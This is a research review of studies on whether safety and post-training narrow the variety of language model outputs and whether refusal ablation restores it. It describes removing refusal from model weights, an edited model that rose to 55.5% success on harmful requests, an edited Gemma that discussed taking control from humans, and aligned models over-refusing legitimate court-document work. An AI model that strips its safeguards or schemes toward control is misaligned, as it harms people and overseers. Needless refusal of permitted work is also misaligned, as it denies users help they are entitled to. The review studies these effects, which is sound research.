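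The way the score is calculated explains part of this pattern. Suppose the average denominator in a dataset is 0.25, and people split 90 to 10 on one question and 60 to 40 on another. A model that predicts 100 to 0 both times scores 60 on the first question and −60 on the second, while a model that predicts 50 to 50 both times scores −60 and then 60. So a base model that spreads its probability because it has not understood the questions would also beat a confident model when opinion is divided. Base models did score low overall. The best reached 15.9, compared with 40.8 for the best tuned model in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their advantage on divided questions may come partly from not understanding the questions and partly from a better picture of human disagreement.

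Hu and colleagues tried to separate the good and bad effects of tuning with a mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect into the part that acts through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. On average, lower entropy in the tuned models' predictions accounted for a loss of 1.74 points, while everything else about tuning accounted for a gain of 6.46 points. They attribute the gain mainly to better instruction-following.

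For base models, Hu and colleagues used the probability of each option as the next token, but they asked tuned models to write percentages because tuned models scored better that way. A tuned model could write "50% A, 50% B" and still choose A every time it was asked the question directly. The benchmark therefore measures how well tuned models can describe disagreement, and may understate how uniform their own answers are.

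Hu and colleagues explain the trade-off with two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pretraining minimises $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, where $p$ is the distribution of human text and $q$ is the model's. This is infinite if the model gives no probability to something people write, so the model has to give some probability to all of it. The reinforcement learning commonly used in post-training minimises $D_{KL}(q \,\|\, \sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is a target distribution that favours highly rewarded answers. If the target divides its probability equally between two answers and the model gives only one of them, this second divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the first would be infinite. A model trained on the second objective can therefore drop a good answer with only a small penalty.

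This cannot be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of objective as pretraining, and in Olmo 3's Think line it caused almost all the loss of variety. The data are the more likely cause there, because a model that faithfully covers the answers of two teachers will be about as narrow as the teachers. Hu and colleagues describe a case that fits this explanation, the Centaur models, which are Llama models fine-tuned on records of psychology experiments in which many people answered the same questions differently. The larger Centaur scored 8.54 and Meta's Instruct version of the same base model scored 16.56, both better than the base model. But Centaur improved while keeping the base model's performance on divided questions. Further training need not make a model narrower if the training data are varied.

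### Wording, length and the meaning of uncertainty

Some results from 2026 complicate the view that post-training reduces variety in general. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three base models of 7 or 8 billion weights with their instruction-tuned versions on three multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they sampled five written explanations of the chosen answer. They measured the richness of the wording by the share of distinct two-word sequences, and the overlap among the five explanations by Self-BLEU.

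Richness of wording fell in six of the nine comparisons and rose in three. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, it rose from 0.719 to 0.750 for Mistral and from 0.709 to 0.731 for Llama 3.1. But overlap between explanations increased in all nine comparisons. Variety across Mistral's explanations, measured as one minus Self-BLEU, fell from 0.813 to 0.626 on a set of school science questions, the largest drop of the nine. So a tuned model could use a wider vocabulary in its explanations and still repeat itself from one explanation to the next.

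Proskurina and colleagues then controlled for differences in answer and length. They kept only the CommonsenseQA questions on which the base and tuned versions chose the same answer, and cut each pair of explanations to the same length. Variety across explanations still fell in all three models, by between 0.012 and 0.069, compared with between 0.041 and 0.088 on the full set of questions. The comparison is loose because the matched set leaves out some questions, but it suggests that changes in answer and length account for part of the apparent loss. Their study does not cover variety of meaning, where Karouzos and colleagues found the steepest falls.

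*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) is mainly concerned with length. Post-trained models usually write longer answers than base models, and many measures of variety change with length even when nothing else does. The branching factor gives every answer equal weight, whatever its length. For example, a model might produce a 10-token answer with an entropy of 1 nat per token and a 90-token answer with 0.1 nats per token. Averaging the two rates gives 0.55 nats, a branching factor of 1.73. Averaging over all 100 tokens gives 0.19 nats, an effective number of 1.21.

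Cheng and colleagues therefore start from the total entropy of an answer, including the uncertainty over when it will end. For any given prompt, this total splits into two parts:

$$H_{\text{total}} = H_{\text{length}} + H_{\text{content}}$$

Uncertainty about a model's output can be split into uncertainty over length and uncertainty over content once the length is known. One study estimated both for several model families on sentence completion, mathematics, coding and stories. Fine-tuning generally lowered uncertainty, in agreement with the other studies, but by amounts that varied widely across tasks. In base models, longer answers tended to have less entropy per token, as if the model were running on into predictable text. Fine-tuning usually shifted this relationship in a positive direction, so that longer answers stayed informative.

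Cheng and colleagues also found that, after controlling for model family, task, prompt and length, the correlation between entropy per token and variety of meaning was nearly three times as strong in fine-tuned models as in base models. They take this to mean that fine-tuned models turn uncertainty into different meanings more efficiently. However, the correlation can strengthen even when both entropy and variety fall sharply. Karouzos and colleagues found that length did not explain the differences in variety between their models.

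In a base model, much of the uncertainty over the next token may be about wording, or may lead to text that no reader would want. An aligned model has less uncertainty, but a larger share of it seems to concern what the answer will say. The same increase in token entropy could therefore increase variety of meaning by quite different amounts in the two models, and a study of jailbroken models that reports only entropy would not show this difference.

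## How much of that loss is due to safety training?

Comparing a base model with its aligned version cannot isolate the effect of safety training, because the two differ in many other ways. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) attributes the loss to debiasing, the effort to remove prejudiced or offensive output, based on a comparison of base and chat models. But the chat models had also been through the rest of post-training, which could explain the loss equally well. Karouzos and colleagues list earlier studies that traced the loss to preference optimisation in storytelling, to the reward stage in creative tasks and to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning. Any of these stages can include safety examples.

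How much variety safety training removes also depends on what training came before it. If a base model has 12 effective answers to a prompt, safety data alone might lower this to 8, the rest of post-training alone to 3, and both together to 2.5. Safety training would then remove four answers if it came first and half an answer if it came last. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a jailbroken model, because a jailbreak leaves the other training in place. Similarly, in Olmo 3, preference optimisation removed little variety from the line of models that had already lost most of it.

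### The safety data in Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers published their training data, so readers can check how much of it concerned safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused most of Olmo 3's post-training recipe, reprints a breakdown by dataset. One safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplied 10,957 of about 2.1 million supervised fine-tuning examples (0.5%) and 2,203 of about 150,000 preference pairs (1.5%). By comparison, 227,579 of the fine-tuning examples taught the model to use tools.

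These percentages are a minimum. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, notes that Olmo 3's instruction data also contains rows derived from another safety dataset, WildGuardMix, and replies that open with a refusal. Even if all the safety data were ten times the size of CoCoNot, it would make up only about 5% of the fine-tuning examples. The Think line lost most of its variety while training on data that, according to the developers' paper, *Olmo 3* (2025), was meant to teach skills such as mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation.

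A small share of the data could still have a large effect. Huang, Chen and Dong (*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, 2026) used 8,192 examples, fewer than CoCoNot contains, to teach base models to give safe replies to harmful prompts. But their models were trained on nothing else at that stage, whereas Olmo 3's safety examples were mixed with millions of others. Given the counts, safety data probably did not cause most of the loss on mathematics or stories, but this remains possible.

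A better test would train two models from the same base on the same data, except that one would get no safety examples, and compare the variety of their answers. Removing those examples is practical. *How I Aligned Your Model* filtered Olmo 3's instruction data to remove the WildGuardMix rows and the replies that open with a refusal, although its purpose was to add new safety data, not to study variety.

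### How refusal alone narrows a model's output

The earlier formula for a model that refuses with probability $\rho$ explains part of safety training's effect. The total entropy is $h(\rho)$, the entropy of the choice between refusing and answering, plus the entropies of the refusals and the answers, each weighted by how often they occur. For example, a model might refuse 95% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise give one of 20 equally likely answers. The choice to refuse contributes 0.199 nats, the refusals contribute nothing, and the answers contribute $0.05 \times \log 20$, or 0.150 nats. The total is 0.348 nats, or 1.4 effective answers. If the model stops refusing, the effective number rises fourteenfold to 20, even though the 20 answers and their relative probabilities are unchanged.

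The table repeats this calculation for other rates of refusal, again with one refusal wording and 20 possible answers.

| Probability of refusal | Effective number of replies | After refusal is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 20.5 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 18.1 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 8.9 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 1.4 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 20 |

Removing refusal changes almost nothing on a harmless prompt, which the model almost never refuses. At a refusal rate of 1%, removing refusal slightly lowers the effective number, because an occasional refusal counts as one more possible reply. The calculation therefore predicts that removing refusal will widen a model's output mainly on prompts the model used to refuse. A later section compares this prediction with measurements on refusal-ablated models.

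Varied refusals change the result. If the model that refuses 95% of the time has ten equally likely refusal wordings, its effective number of replies is 12.6 before refusal is removed. With 30 wordings it is 36, so removing refusal would lower the measured variety to 20. In general, if $D_{\text{refusals}}$ and $D_{\text{answers}}$ are the effective numbers of refusals and answers, removing refusal increases variety only when

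$$D_{\text{answers}} > D_{\text{refusals}} \times e^{h(\rho)/\rho}$$

The last factor is 1.23 when the refusal rate is 95% and 4 when it is 50%. A measure based on meaning would count the 30 refusals as close to one reply, so it could show a large gain in variety where a measure based on wording shows a loss.

Averages can also mislead. Suppose a test set has 100 prompts, each with 20 equally likely answers, but the model refuses five of the prompts 95% of the time, always in the same words. Removing refusal raises the effective number of answers, computed from the average entropy, from 17.5 to 20. A report of "14% more variety" would be accurate, but the whole increase would come from those five prompts.

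All of this assumes that removing refusals doesn't change the relative probabilities of the other answers. Huang and colleagues split a model's output in the same way, into safe and unsafe replies, and point out that training can change the probabilities within each group without changing how often the model is safe. They trained models on safe replies to harmful prompts, then fine-tuned them further until the safety rate was back near its starting point. In a 2-billion-parameter model, each token of the original safe replies was still about 1.4 times as likely, on average, as in the base model. The difference was larger for models with more safety training. Fine-tuning away the refusals therefore may not restore the earlier distribution of answers.

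### Repetitive refusals

The calculation matters most if real refusals are repetitive. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) provide some early evidence in *RLCD*. They started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model and had a language model write pairs of replies, one after a hint to be harmless and one after a hint to be harmful. They trained a preference model to favour the first kind, then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scored highly. They repeated this for helpfulness and for story outlines, changing only the goal and the prompts, so the comparison holds more constant than most.

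The measure of variety was the share of two-word sequences that were distinct in a 10,000-word sample of each model's replies, using at most the first 20 words of each reply.

| Prompts and training goal | Base model | After training, pairs from a 7B model | After training, pairs from a 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 74.0% | 42.5% | 68.8% |
| Helpfulness | 76.5% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| Story outlines | 79.0% | 72.8% | 74.6% |

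With pairs from the smaller model, training for harmlessness caused a large drop, while training for helpfulness caused none. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to similarly worded refusals, many of them appropriate. With pairs from the larger model, most of the drop disappeared, even though the assistant still had 7 billion weights. The loss therefore depended on the data and was not an inevitable result of harmlessness training.

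The measure compares replies to different prompts, so it shows that the model repeated itself across conversations but gives little evidence of how much its replies to a single prompt would vary. It also covers only the wording at the start of each reply, where refusals are likely to be most alike. The models were also small by today's standards.

Huang and colleagues built four training sets that paired the same harmful prompts with increasingly varied refusals. The first used a single fixed sentence for every prompt, and the second used ten stock sentences. The third used replies written by Qwen3-8B, an existing aligned model, and the fourth used versions of those replies rewritten in ten styles, including poetic, technical and witty. Base models trained on the more varied sets reached higher safety rates. Further fine-tuning eroded the refusals, and among models that started with the same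 safety rate, those trained on less varied refusals lost their safety faster. This happened even when the new data was an ordinary instruction dataset with no particular connection to safety.

The experiment measured safety, not variety, so it doesn't show how repetitive each model became. It does suggest that making refusals identical doesn't improve safety. By the calculation above, replacing one fixed refusal sentence with ten equally likely ones would raise the effective number of replies from 1.4 to 12.6, and a jailbreak would then appear to add much less variety.

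### The first few tokens

Safety training seems to act mostly at the start of a reply. Huang and colleagues cite *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) for the finding that the changes concentrate in the first tokens, and their own theory helps to explain why. Consider a small change to the model's next-token scores at one point in a reply. Its effect on the overall safety rate is proportional to the weight

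$$w_t = P(y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1} \mid x)\; s_t\,(1 - s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the probability that the finished reply will be safe, given the tokens so far. The effect also depends on how strongly the change favours tokens typical of safe replies over those typical of unsafe ones.

Before the first token, a model that is equally likely to refuse or comply has a weight of $1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Suppose half its replies begin with an apology, and that after apologizing it refuses 99% of the time. The weight after the apology is $0.5 \times 0.99 \times 0.01 \approx 0.005$, which is about fifty times smaller. Once the opening has settled whether the model will refuse, later tokens can barely change the safety rate.

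Refusals also tend to begin similarly, even when their full wording differs. The ten stock sentences that Huang and colleagues used begin with only five different words, and six of them begin with "I'm" or "Sorry". If each sentence is equally likely, the effective number of opening words is 4.4.

A change to the first token can still have a large effect on variety. The entropy of a whole reply is the entropy of its first token plus the average entropy of what follows:

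$$H(Y) = H(Y_1) + \sum_{y_1} P(y_1)\, H(Y_{2:N} \mid y_1)$$

If "Sorry" leads to one fixed refusal and "Sure" leads to 20 equally likely answers, a model that starts its reply with "Sorry" 95% of the time and "Sure" the other 5% has 1.4 effective replies. Safety training could have produced this by changing the probabilities of those two words without changing what follows them.

In that case, a jailbreak that restores "Sure" would give access to the 20 answers the aligned model already had, but not to the base model's wider range. The opening might also keep the answer narrow, as Yang and Holtzman's experiment suggests. On harmless prompts, the aligned model already opens helpfully, so changing only the first tokens of refusals should make little difference.

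### Effects on harmless answers

Safety training might affect harmless answers in other ways. A model may over-refuse, declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. It may also hedge by adding warnings or avoiding a definite position. If training rewards caution across many topics, answers on all of them could drift toward the same safe phrases.

Yang and colleagues saw an extreme form of this when they trained a model with an older method, in which a language model judges which of two replies is better, and gave the judge worked examples that dealt only with harmlessness. The trained model fell back on one generic reply that apologised, said it was unsure how to help and offered to ask questions. It gave almost the same reply to someone who wanted to break into a storage shed and to someone who mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta. Yang and colleagues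 suspect that the judge's examples had crowded out helpfulness. While developing their own method, they also found that if the hints mentioned politeness, the model quickly learned to earn reward by starting most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry".

These cases show that poorly balanced safety training can reduce the variety of harmless answers, but not that it accounts for the losses in current models. Over-refusal would have to be very common to matter, since in the earlier table a refusal rate of 20% lowered the effective number only from 20 to 18.1. On a plain count of effective answers, refusals with identical wording could explain the drop in Olmo 3's stories from 6.9 to about 2.6 only if the model refused about 78% of the requests. At that rate, the judge model would hardly have preferred the post-trained models' stories so strongly.

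The results are similar in mathematics. Karouzos and colleagues found that, after supervised fine-tuning, the Think model kept only 36% of the base model's variety on grade-school problems but solved 92% of them. At most a small share of its answers can therefore have been refusals.

Hedging is harder to rule out, because it could lower measured variety without removing any answers. For example, 20 answers with nothing in common have a Vendi score of 20. If the same long warning were added to each, raising the similarity between any two to 0.5, the score would fall to 8.1, even though the answers were otherwise unchanged. Hedging seems an unlikely explanation for mathematics or stories, where warnings would be out of place, but it is plausible for medical advice or contested questions.

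On PRISM's contested questions, Karouzos and colleagues also used a program that classifies whether two texts contradict each other. The Think model's answers had become much more alike by embedding distance, but they still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. For the Instruct model, contradictions no longer outnumbered agreements. Its answers may have converged on a cautious middle position or, just as easily, on one side, and the scores don't show which. It is also unclear whether Think's contradictions reflect a real range of views, because Karouzos and colleagues say they might be incoherence.

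In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues more broadly that safety training and creativity conflict, and notes that many researchers attribute the sameness of creative output to post-training driven by safety objectives. Dhingra's sources for this include a 2023 study of reinforcement learning from human feedback by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues. Karouzos and colleagues cite the same study for a loss of variety in summarisation, a task with little obvious connection to safety, so it supports a claim about post-training in general. Dhingra also cites a more specific finding that reward models trained for safety penalise dialects such as African American English. If so, safety training could discourage a whole way of writing, even when the content is harmless, and removing refusals afterwards would not obviously restore it.

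### Intended and unintended convergence

Safety training is meant to produce some convergence. Dhingra argues that whether variety is good depends on the task. A user who wants story ideas benefits from different answers, but a model should respond the same way to a request for help with a weapon, however the user phrases it. If twenty people send the same harmful request to the model that refuses 95% of the time, the chance that at least one of them gets an answer is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Developers therefore want refusal on such prompts to be as close to certain as possible, and the resulting low entropy is a sign of success.

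This argument applies to the decision to refuse, so refusals can still differ in wording, and safe answers can vary too. In Dhingra's example, someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The answers should agree on the facts and avoid dangerous doses, but cover a range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy. Some developers now train models to give partial help of this kind instead of a flat refusal, so a safe reply can be long, informative and different each time. This makes the division between refusals and answers less exact.

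In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) accepts that developers deliberately narrow behaviour toward what they consider safe, but argues that post-training also narrows other behaviour unintentionally. Rios-Sialer attributes most of the pressure toward sameness to pretraining, where models amplify whatever is already common in their data, with post-training adding to it. The paper argues for studying the problem and does not measure how much of post-training's contribution comes from safety data. Rios-Sialer also warns that giving up variety does not guarantee safety, since fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task can make both base and aligned models behave badly well beyond that task.

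## Does removing refusal from the weights bring variety back?

An aligned model and its refusal-ablated version had the same training, so comparing them avoids most of the problems of comparing a base model with an assistant. Few researchers have compared their variety, and the results conflict. Removing refusal widened the spread of answers in some models, narrowed it in others, and often hardly changed it.

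### Simulated voters in Taiwan

Ku and colleagues tested whether a language model could stand in for survey respondents. They used a telephone survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan, taken after the January 2024 elections. Each prompt gave five demographic facts about one respondent and that person's real answers to 28 questions. The model then predicted the person's answers to 14 other questions, on topics such as trust in political parties, the economy, and whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification. The prompt also included how the population as a whole had answered. Each of the 14 questions had usable answers from between 593 and 610 respondents.

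The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, each in aligned and refusal-ablated versions. Accuracy is the share of answers the model predicted exactly. A variance ratio of 1 means the simulated answers were as spread out as the real ones.

| Model | Variance ratio, aligned | Variance ratio, refusal-ablated | Accuracy, aligned | Accuracy, refusal-ablated | Change in accuracy (points) |
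|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 51.3% | 45.2% | −6.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.84 | 0.76 | 52.1% | 52.0% | −0.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 47.6% | 45.4% | −2.3 |

Removing refusal raised the ratio slightly in gpt-oss, lowered it in Qwen3.5 and cut it by a third in Gemma 3. Ku and colleagues suggest that alignment had been limiting gpt-oss's diversity and helping to maintain Gemma 3's. The results contradict the idea that safety training narrows every model in the same way.

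Ku and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeat runs for these ratios. With about 600 respondents, chance differences in who took part would typically move the ratio for a single question by about 3%, far too little to explain Gemma 3's fall. The evidence for gpt-oss's rise is weaker. If the average covers all 14 questions, an increase of 0.70 on just one question would produce the whole rise, and the aligned model's ratios already ranged from 0.32 on a question about strong leaders to 1.24 on the question about independence. Each result also comes from a single edited copy of the model, and a different edit might have given a different number.

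Ku and colleagues first suspected that the models were hedging on the independence question, but ended up treating this as a tentative and secondary explanation. The question is the most politically sensitive of the 14, so safety training might affect it most, and the models predicted only 23% of the answers correctly on average, against 56% for a random forest trained on the survey. But hedging toward the middle of the scale should make the simulated answers too similar, and two of the three aligned models spread them more widely than real people did. Removing refusal lowered gpt-oss's accuracy on this question from 28.2% to 18.6% and raised Gemma 3's from 12.0% to 18.5%.

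### Spread across people and spread across answers

Because the variance ratio captures spread across simulated people, a jailbroken model could become more random without changing it. Let $Y$ be a simulated answer and $R$ the respondent whom the prompt describes. The variance of the answers has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}\big(E[Y \mid R]\big) + E\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid R)\big]$$

The first term is large when the model's typical answer differs from one respondent to another. The second is large when the model's answer for the same respondent changes between attempts. Only the second term concerns repeated answers to one prompt.

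A model that always answers 2 for half the respondents and always answers 3 for the rest has a standard deviation of 0.5, and so does a model that picks 2 or 3 at random for everyone. Their variance ratios are therefore the same, but the first model has one effective answer per prompt and the second has two. The published ratios can't show whether a change came from differences between respondents or from randomness in the answers for each one. Gemma 3's ratio could have fallen because the edited model drew fewer distinctions between respondents, even if its answers for each one had become less predictable.

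The population figures in the prompt also make the ratio harder to interpret. A model that ignored the respondent and drew its answers from those figures would have a ratio close to 1, so a high ratio can occur without a broader range of views in the model itself.

### Repeated bets on the same evidence

A newer comparison, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), does repeat its prompts. Fafuła asked models to play the research director of an investment fund and bet on whether a share would rise or fall over the coming week. He tested a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion, and a refusal-ablated version of each. All four received the same 1,080 prompts, which contained analyst reports and a debate transcript and covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks. Each model answered each prompt five times at a temperature of 1.0, for a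 total of 21,600 decisions. The aligned models never refused, so any difference between versions is a side effect of the edit.

The bets were almost equally stable in all four models, and the five answers to a prompt differed on only 5% to 9% of prompts. If the less likely bet had the same probability on every prompt, that probability would be between 1% and 2%, which corresponds to about 1.1 effective answers. Five draws per prompt are too few to rule out that most bets were certain and a small share were close to a coin toss. In either case, removing refusal did not make the decision noticeably more random.

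Removing refusal did make the models predict a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, and both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. A shift like this can leave variety nearly unchanged. For example, a model that went from predicting a rise 50% of the time to 62.2% would go from 2 effective answers to 1.94 over the whole set of decisions.

The models also had to choose a time horizon of one, two or four weeks, and here Qwen did become more varied. The aligned version chose one week about 95% of the time, and the refusal-ablated version about 55%. Its effective number of horizons rose from about 1.2 to between 2.0 and 2.7, depending on how the remaining choices split between two and four weeks. Both versions of Gemma chose one week more than 99% of the time.

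The Qwen result is the clearest case of variety increasing on a task with no refusals. But the percentages pool all the prompts, so they have the same weakness as the variance ratio. The edited model may have assigned different horizons to different companies and repeated them on every attempt, or it may have varied its choice for the same company. Fafuła reports how consistent the five attempts were for the bet but not for the horizon.

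Stated confidence was a poor guide to variety. The edited Gemma reported slightly lower confidence than the original and the edited Qwen reported higher confidence, but neither changed its bets more often when given the same prompt repeatedly. Bolder language was a poor guide too. Both edited models used fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertainty" when asked to criticise their own decision, although Fafuła fixed the word list only after the experiment had begun.

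Fafuła argues that the changes are collateral damage because there was no refusal to remove, and because freer expression should have moved confidence in the same direction in both models. The first reason is weaker than it looks, since safety training can teach caution as well as refusal, and an edit aimed at refusal might remove some of that caution too. A loss of caution could explain the greater optimism and reduced talk of risk, but not the drop in Gemma's confidence. The study can't settle the question because it comes from one independent researcher and covers one task in Polish, with edited models from a single publisher.

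### Entropy of free-form answers

*What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* reports the most direct measurement of entropy. Aligned and refusal-ablated versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma answered 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer incorrectly because they believe something false. The entropy of the refusal-ablated models was within a few percent of the originals'. This result needs some caution because LessWrong, an online forum, automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with the help of language models.

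A 5% rise in entropy per token would increase an aligned model's branching factor only from 1.2 to 1.21. Over 100 tokens, this gives about 2.5 times as many effective continuations, a tiny gain compared with the earlier gap between base and aligned models. On this benchmark, *The Alignment Tax* (2026) grouped ten answers per question by wording and found an average of 9.26 groups for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 3.58 for the post-trained version. If the entropy figure is right, removing refusal recovers very little of that kind of loss.

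The content of the answers changed more than their entropy. The edited Qwen made at least one false claim on 30.6% of the questions, up from 18.6%, and Llama's rate rose from 42.2% to 47.7%. Gemma's stayed about the same. The models always output their most likely next token, so sampling noise can't have caused the extra errors. Similarly, the imaginary model described earlier always returned 3 after a jailbreak, which was a new answer but no less predictable than before.

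These figures come from one edit per model, and the post summarises entropy in a single phrase, with no breakdown by model or question. Language models graded the answers and agreed only moderately with human graders. The same graders judged both versions, so the comparison between versions is more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

### Two copies of Gemma 4 in conversation

Short answers to fixed questions leave a model little room to explore. In another, much more open-ended experiment from 2026, two copies of Gemma 4 31B talked to each other for up to 50 turns. The experimenter then repeated this with two copies of a refusal-ablated version. Only the first copy saw the opening message, and each copy received the other's replies as user messages. A conversation ended early after six identical messages in a row.

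One opening offered the models complete freedom and did not mention harm. Both versions tended to end in the same kind of loop, exchanging blissful farewells. An aligned model's tendency to settle into one pattern evidently doesn't depend on its ability to refuse.

The conversations were still distinguishable. The experimenter trained simple classifiers to tell which version had produced a transcript and tested them on transcripts left out of training.

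| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Message lengths and how often conversations ended early | 0.55 |
| Single characters and pairs of characters | 0.64 |
| Single words and pairs of words | 0.80 |
| Embeddings | 0.81 |

Guessing would give about 0.50. Word use was nearly as informative as embeddings, while length and early stopping were barely informative. The original model tended to fall into repeated messages more often, and the edited model's conversations tended to last longer. These differences would be a small sign of greater variety in the edited model, but the classifier that used them did only slightly better than chance.

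Classifier accuracy measures how different two distributions are, not how varied either one is. If the two versions supply equal numbers of transcripts, the best possible accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + \text{TVD}}{2}$$

where TVD is the total variation distance between them. An accuracy of 0.80 implies a distance of at least about 0.6, allowing for sampling error. But if one version always said "goodbye" and the other always said "farewell", a classifier would be right every time, and each version would have a single effective answer.

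The experimenter also tried openings that hinted at harm, and one that openly invited the models to scheme, deceive or harm. The classifiers distinguished the original from the edited version more easily as the suggestion of harm grew stronger. With the most explicit opening, the original soon raised safety concerns, while the edited version went straight to discussing how to take control away from humans. This is the experiment's clearest sign that removing refusal matters most where the original would object. It shows a change of subject but not necessarily more variety, because the edited version might discuss the same few schemes every time.

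A cluster analysis gave a more ambiguous result. The experimenter grouped messages with similar meanings and calculated each group's purity, the share of its messages that carry the group's most common label. Purity was usually higher for the original model than for the edited one. Lower purity could mean that the edited model's messages covered more subjects, or that messages with different labels had become more alike, which would be a loss of variety.

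The experimenter warned that the edit might have changed the model in ways unrelated to refusal, and did not draw firm conclusions from the differences. The public transcripts contain repeated conversations from the same openings, so someone could still use them to measure variety directly.

### Damage that looks like variety

The same warning applies to all these comparisons, because an edit can damage a model, and damage can raise or lower variety. Suppose a model always chooses the same option out of four. If an edit makes it choose at random one time in five, its effective number of answers rises from 1 to 1.8, but the added variety is only noise. Damage can also lower the effective number by making a model repeat itself or fall back on a stock phrase.

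Damage could explain two of the three survey results. On the 14 questions, random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. If the edited gpt-oss guessed at random on 23% of its answers and otherwise behaved as before, its accuracy would fall by the observed 6.1 points. The spread would also grow. On a question about whether the government wastes tax money, this guessing would raise the ratio from the aligned model's 0.73 to at least 0.97. This much damage could easily produce the observed rise in the average, from 0.85 to 0.90.

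Editing could have damaged Gemma 3 in the opposite way, by making it rely less on each respondent's profile. A model that gave every respondent the most common answer would have a ratio of 0 and an accuracy of 46.6%, so this kind of damage would lower the ratio without reducing accuracy much. The results roughly fit this pattern, although both edited models ended up slightly below 46.6%. General damage is a less natural explanation for Qwen3.5, whose ratio fell while its accuracy stayed the same.

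How much removing refusal damages a model's capabilities depends on the model, the edit and the test. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family tested, while scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics mostly held steady. Careless editing is only a small part of the cause, because *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation* reports that Qwen3.5 27B lost 5 to 6 points on TruthfulQA after a careful edit and 6 to 7 after a crude one. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that refusal-ablated reasoning models generally did worse on harmless reasoning tests. This may be relevant to gpt-oss, a reasoning model that lost the most accuracy in the survey. An edit can also be too strong, as in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is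 Learned* (2026), where the strongest setting made the text less coherent.

A nearly unchanged score on a standard capability test is poor evidence that the spread of a model's answers is unchanged. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), removing refusal changed scores on the MMLU exam by at most 2.1 points in six models. Gemma 3 27B went from 76.4% to 76.2%, but its variance ratio fell by a third in the Taiwanese survey. The two studies may have used different edits.

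The software that runs a model can also create differences that look like effects of refusal. In an early trial, Fafuła compared two versions compressed by different methods. The models' bets varied across five attempts on 45% of prompts, compared with 5% to 9% in the later, cleaner experiment. Fafuła attributes most of this instability to a more complicated prompt and compression noise. A later check showed that one edited model came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded those results and collected them again. Ku and colleagues ran gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 in compressed form and report no comparable check.

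A useful control would be an edit of the same size that is unrelated to refusal. If both edits changed variety equally, the cause would be editing in general. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used such a control to study whether models can detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their internal activity. Removing refusal improved detection in all five models tested. Each model's largest gain was between 15 and 58 percentage points, after subtracting false alarms. A random edit of the same size did not improve detection in most settings. So removing refusal can have specific effects on behaviour with no obvious link to refusal, and those effects are not always damage. None of the comparisons of variety included a random edit, so their results could come from refusal, from some other behaviour that the edit disturbed, or from general damage.

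### Prompts that the model used to refuse

The earlier calculation predicted that removing refusal would add variety mainly on prompts that the model used to refuse. Most of the evidence fits this prediction but hardly tests it. The stock bets involved no refusals, and repeated answers were about as consistent after the edit as before, with Qwen's choice of time horizon as the main exception. Entropy on TruthfulQA also barely changed, which fits because few of its questions would lead a model to refuse. However, Arditi and colleagues note that its categories include misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

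The survey results fit the calculation less well. It assumes that removing refusal leaves the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged, so the ratios should have barely moved on ordinary political questions. Gemma 3's ratio fell sharply, which suggests that the assumption fails in at least one model. It may also fail in the stock experiment, where the models became more optimistic even though there were no refusals to remove.

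*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) describes how aligned models can interfere with legitimate legal work. Removing refusal from a Llama model reduced its refusals of safe test prompts to zero. The original model sometimes left crucial details of an offence out of its summaries of court documents. The edited model kept them, so the edit evidently restored content that safety training had suppressed. But this observation comes from a manual inspection of summaries, and it doesn't show that the outputs became more varied, because a model could include the missing details in the same words every time. The edit also made the model much more willing to help with harmful requests, raising their success rate on a standard test from 14.5% to 55.5%.

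No published study appears to have sampled many answers per open-ended prompt from both an aligned model and its refusal-ablated version and compared their variety. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) sampled 50 answers per prompt at each stage of post-training and found that answers had already become alike after supervised fine-tuning. Applying the same procedure to a refusal-ablated model would take little extra work.

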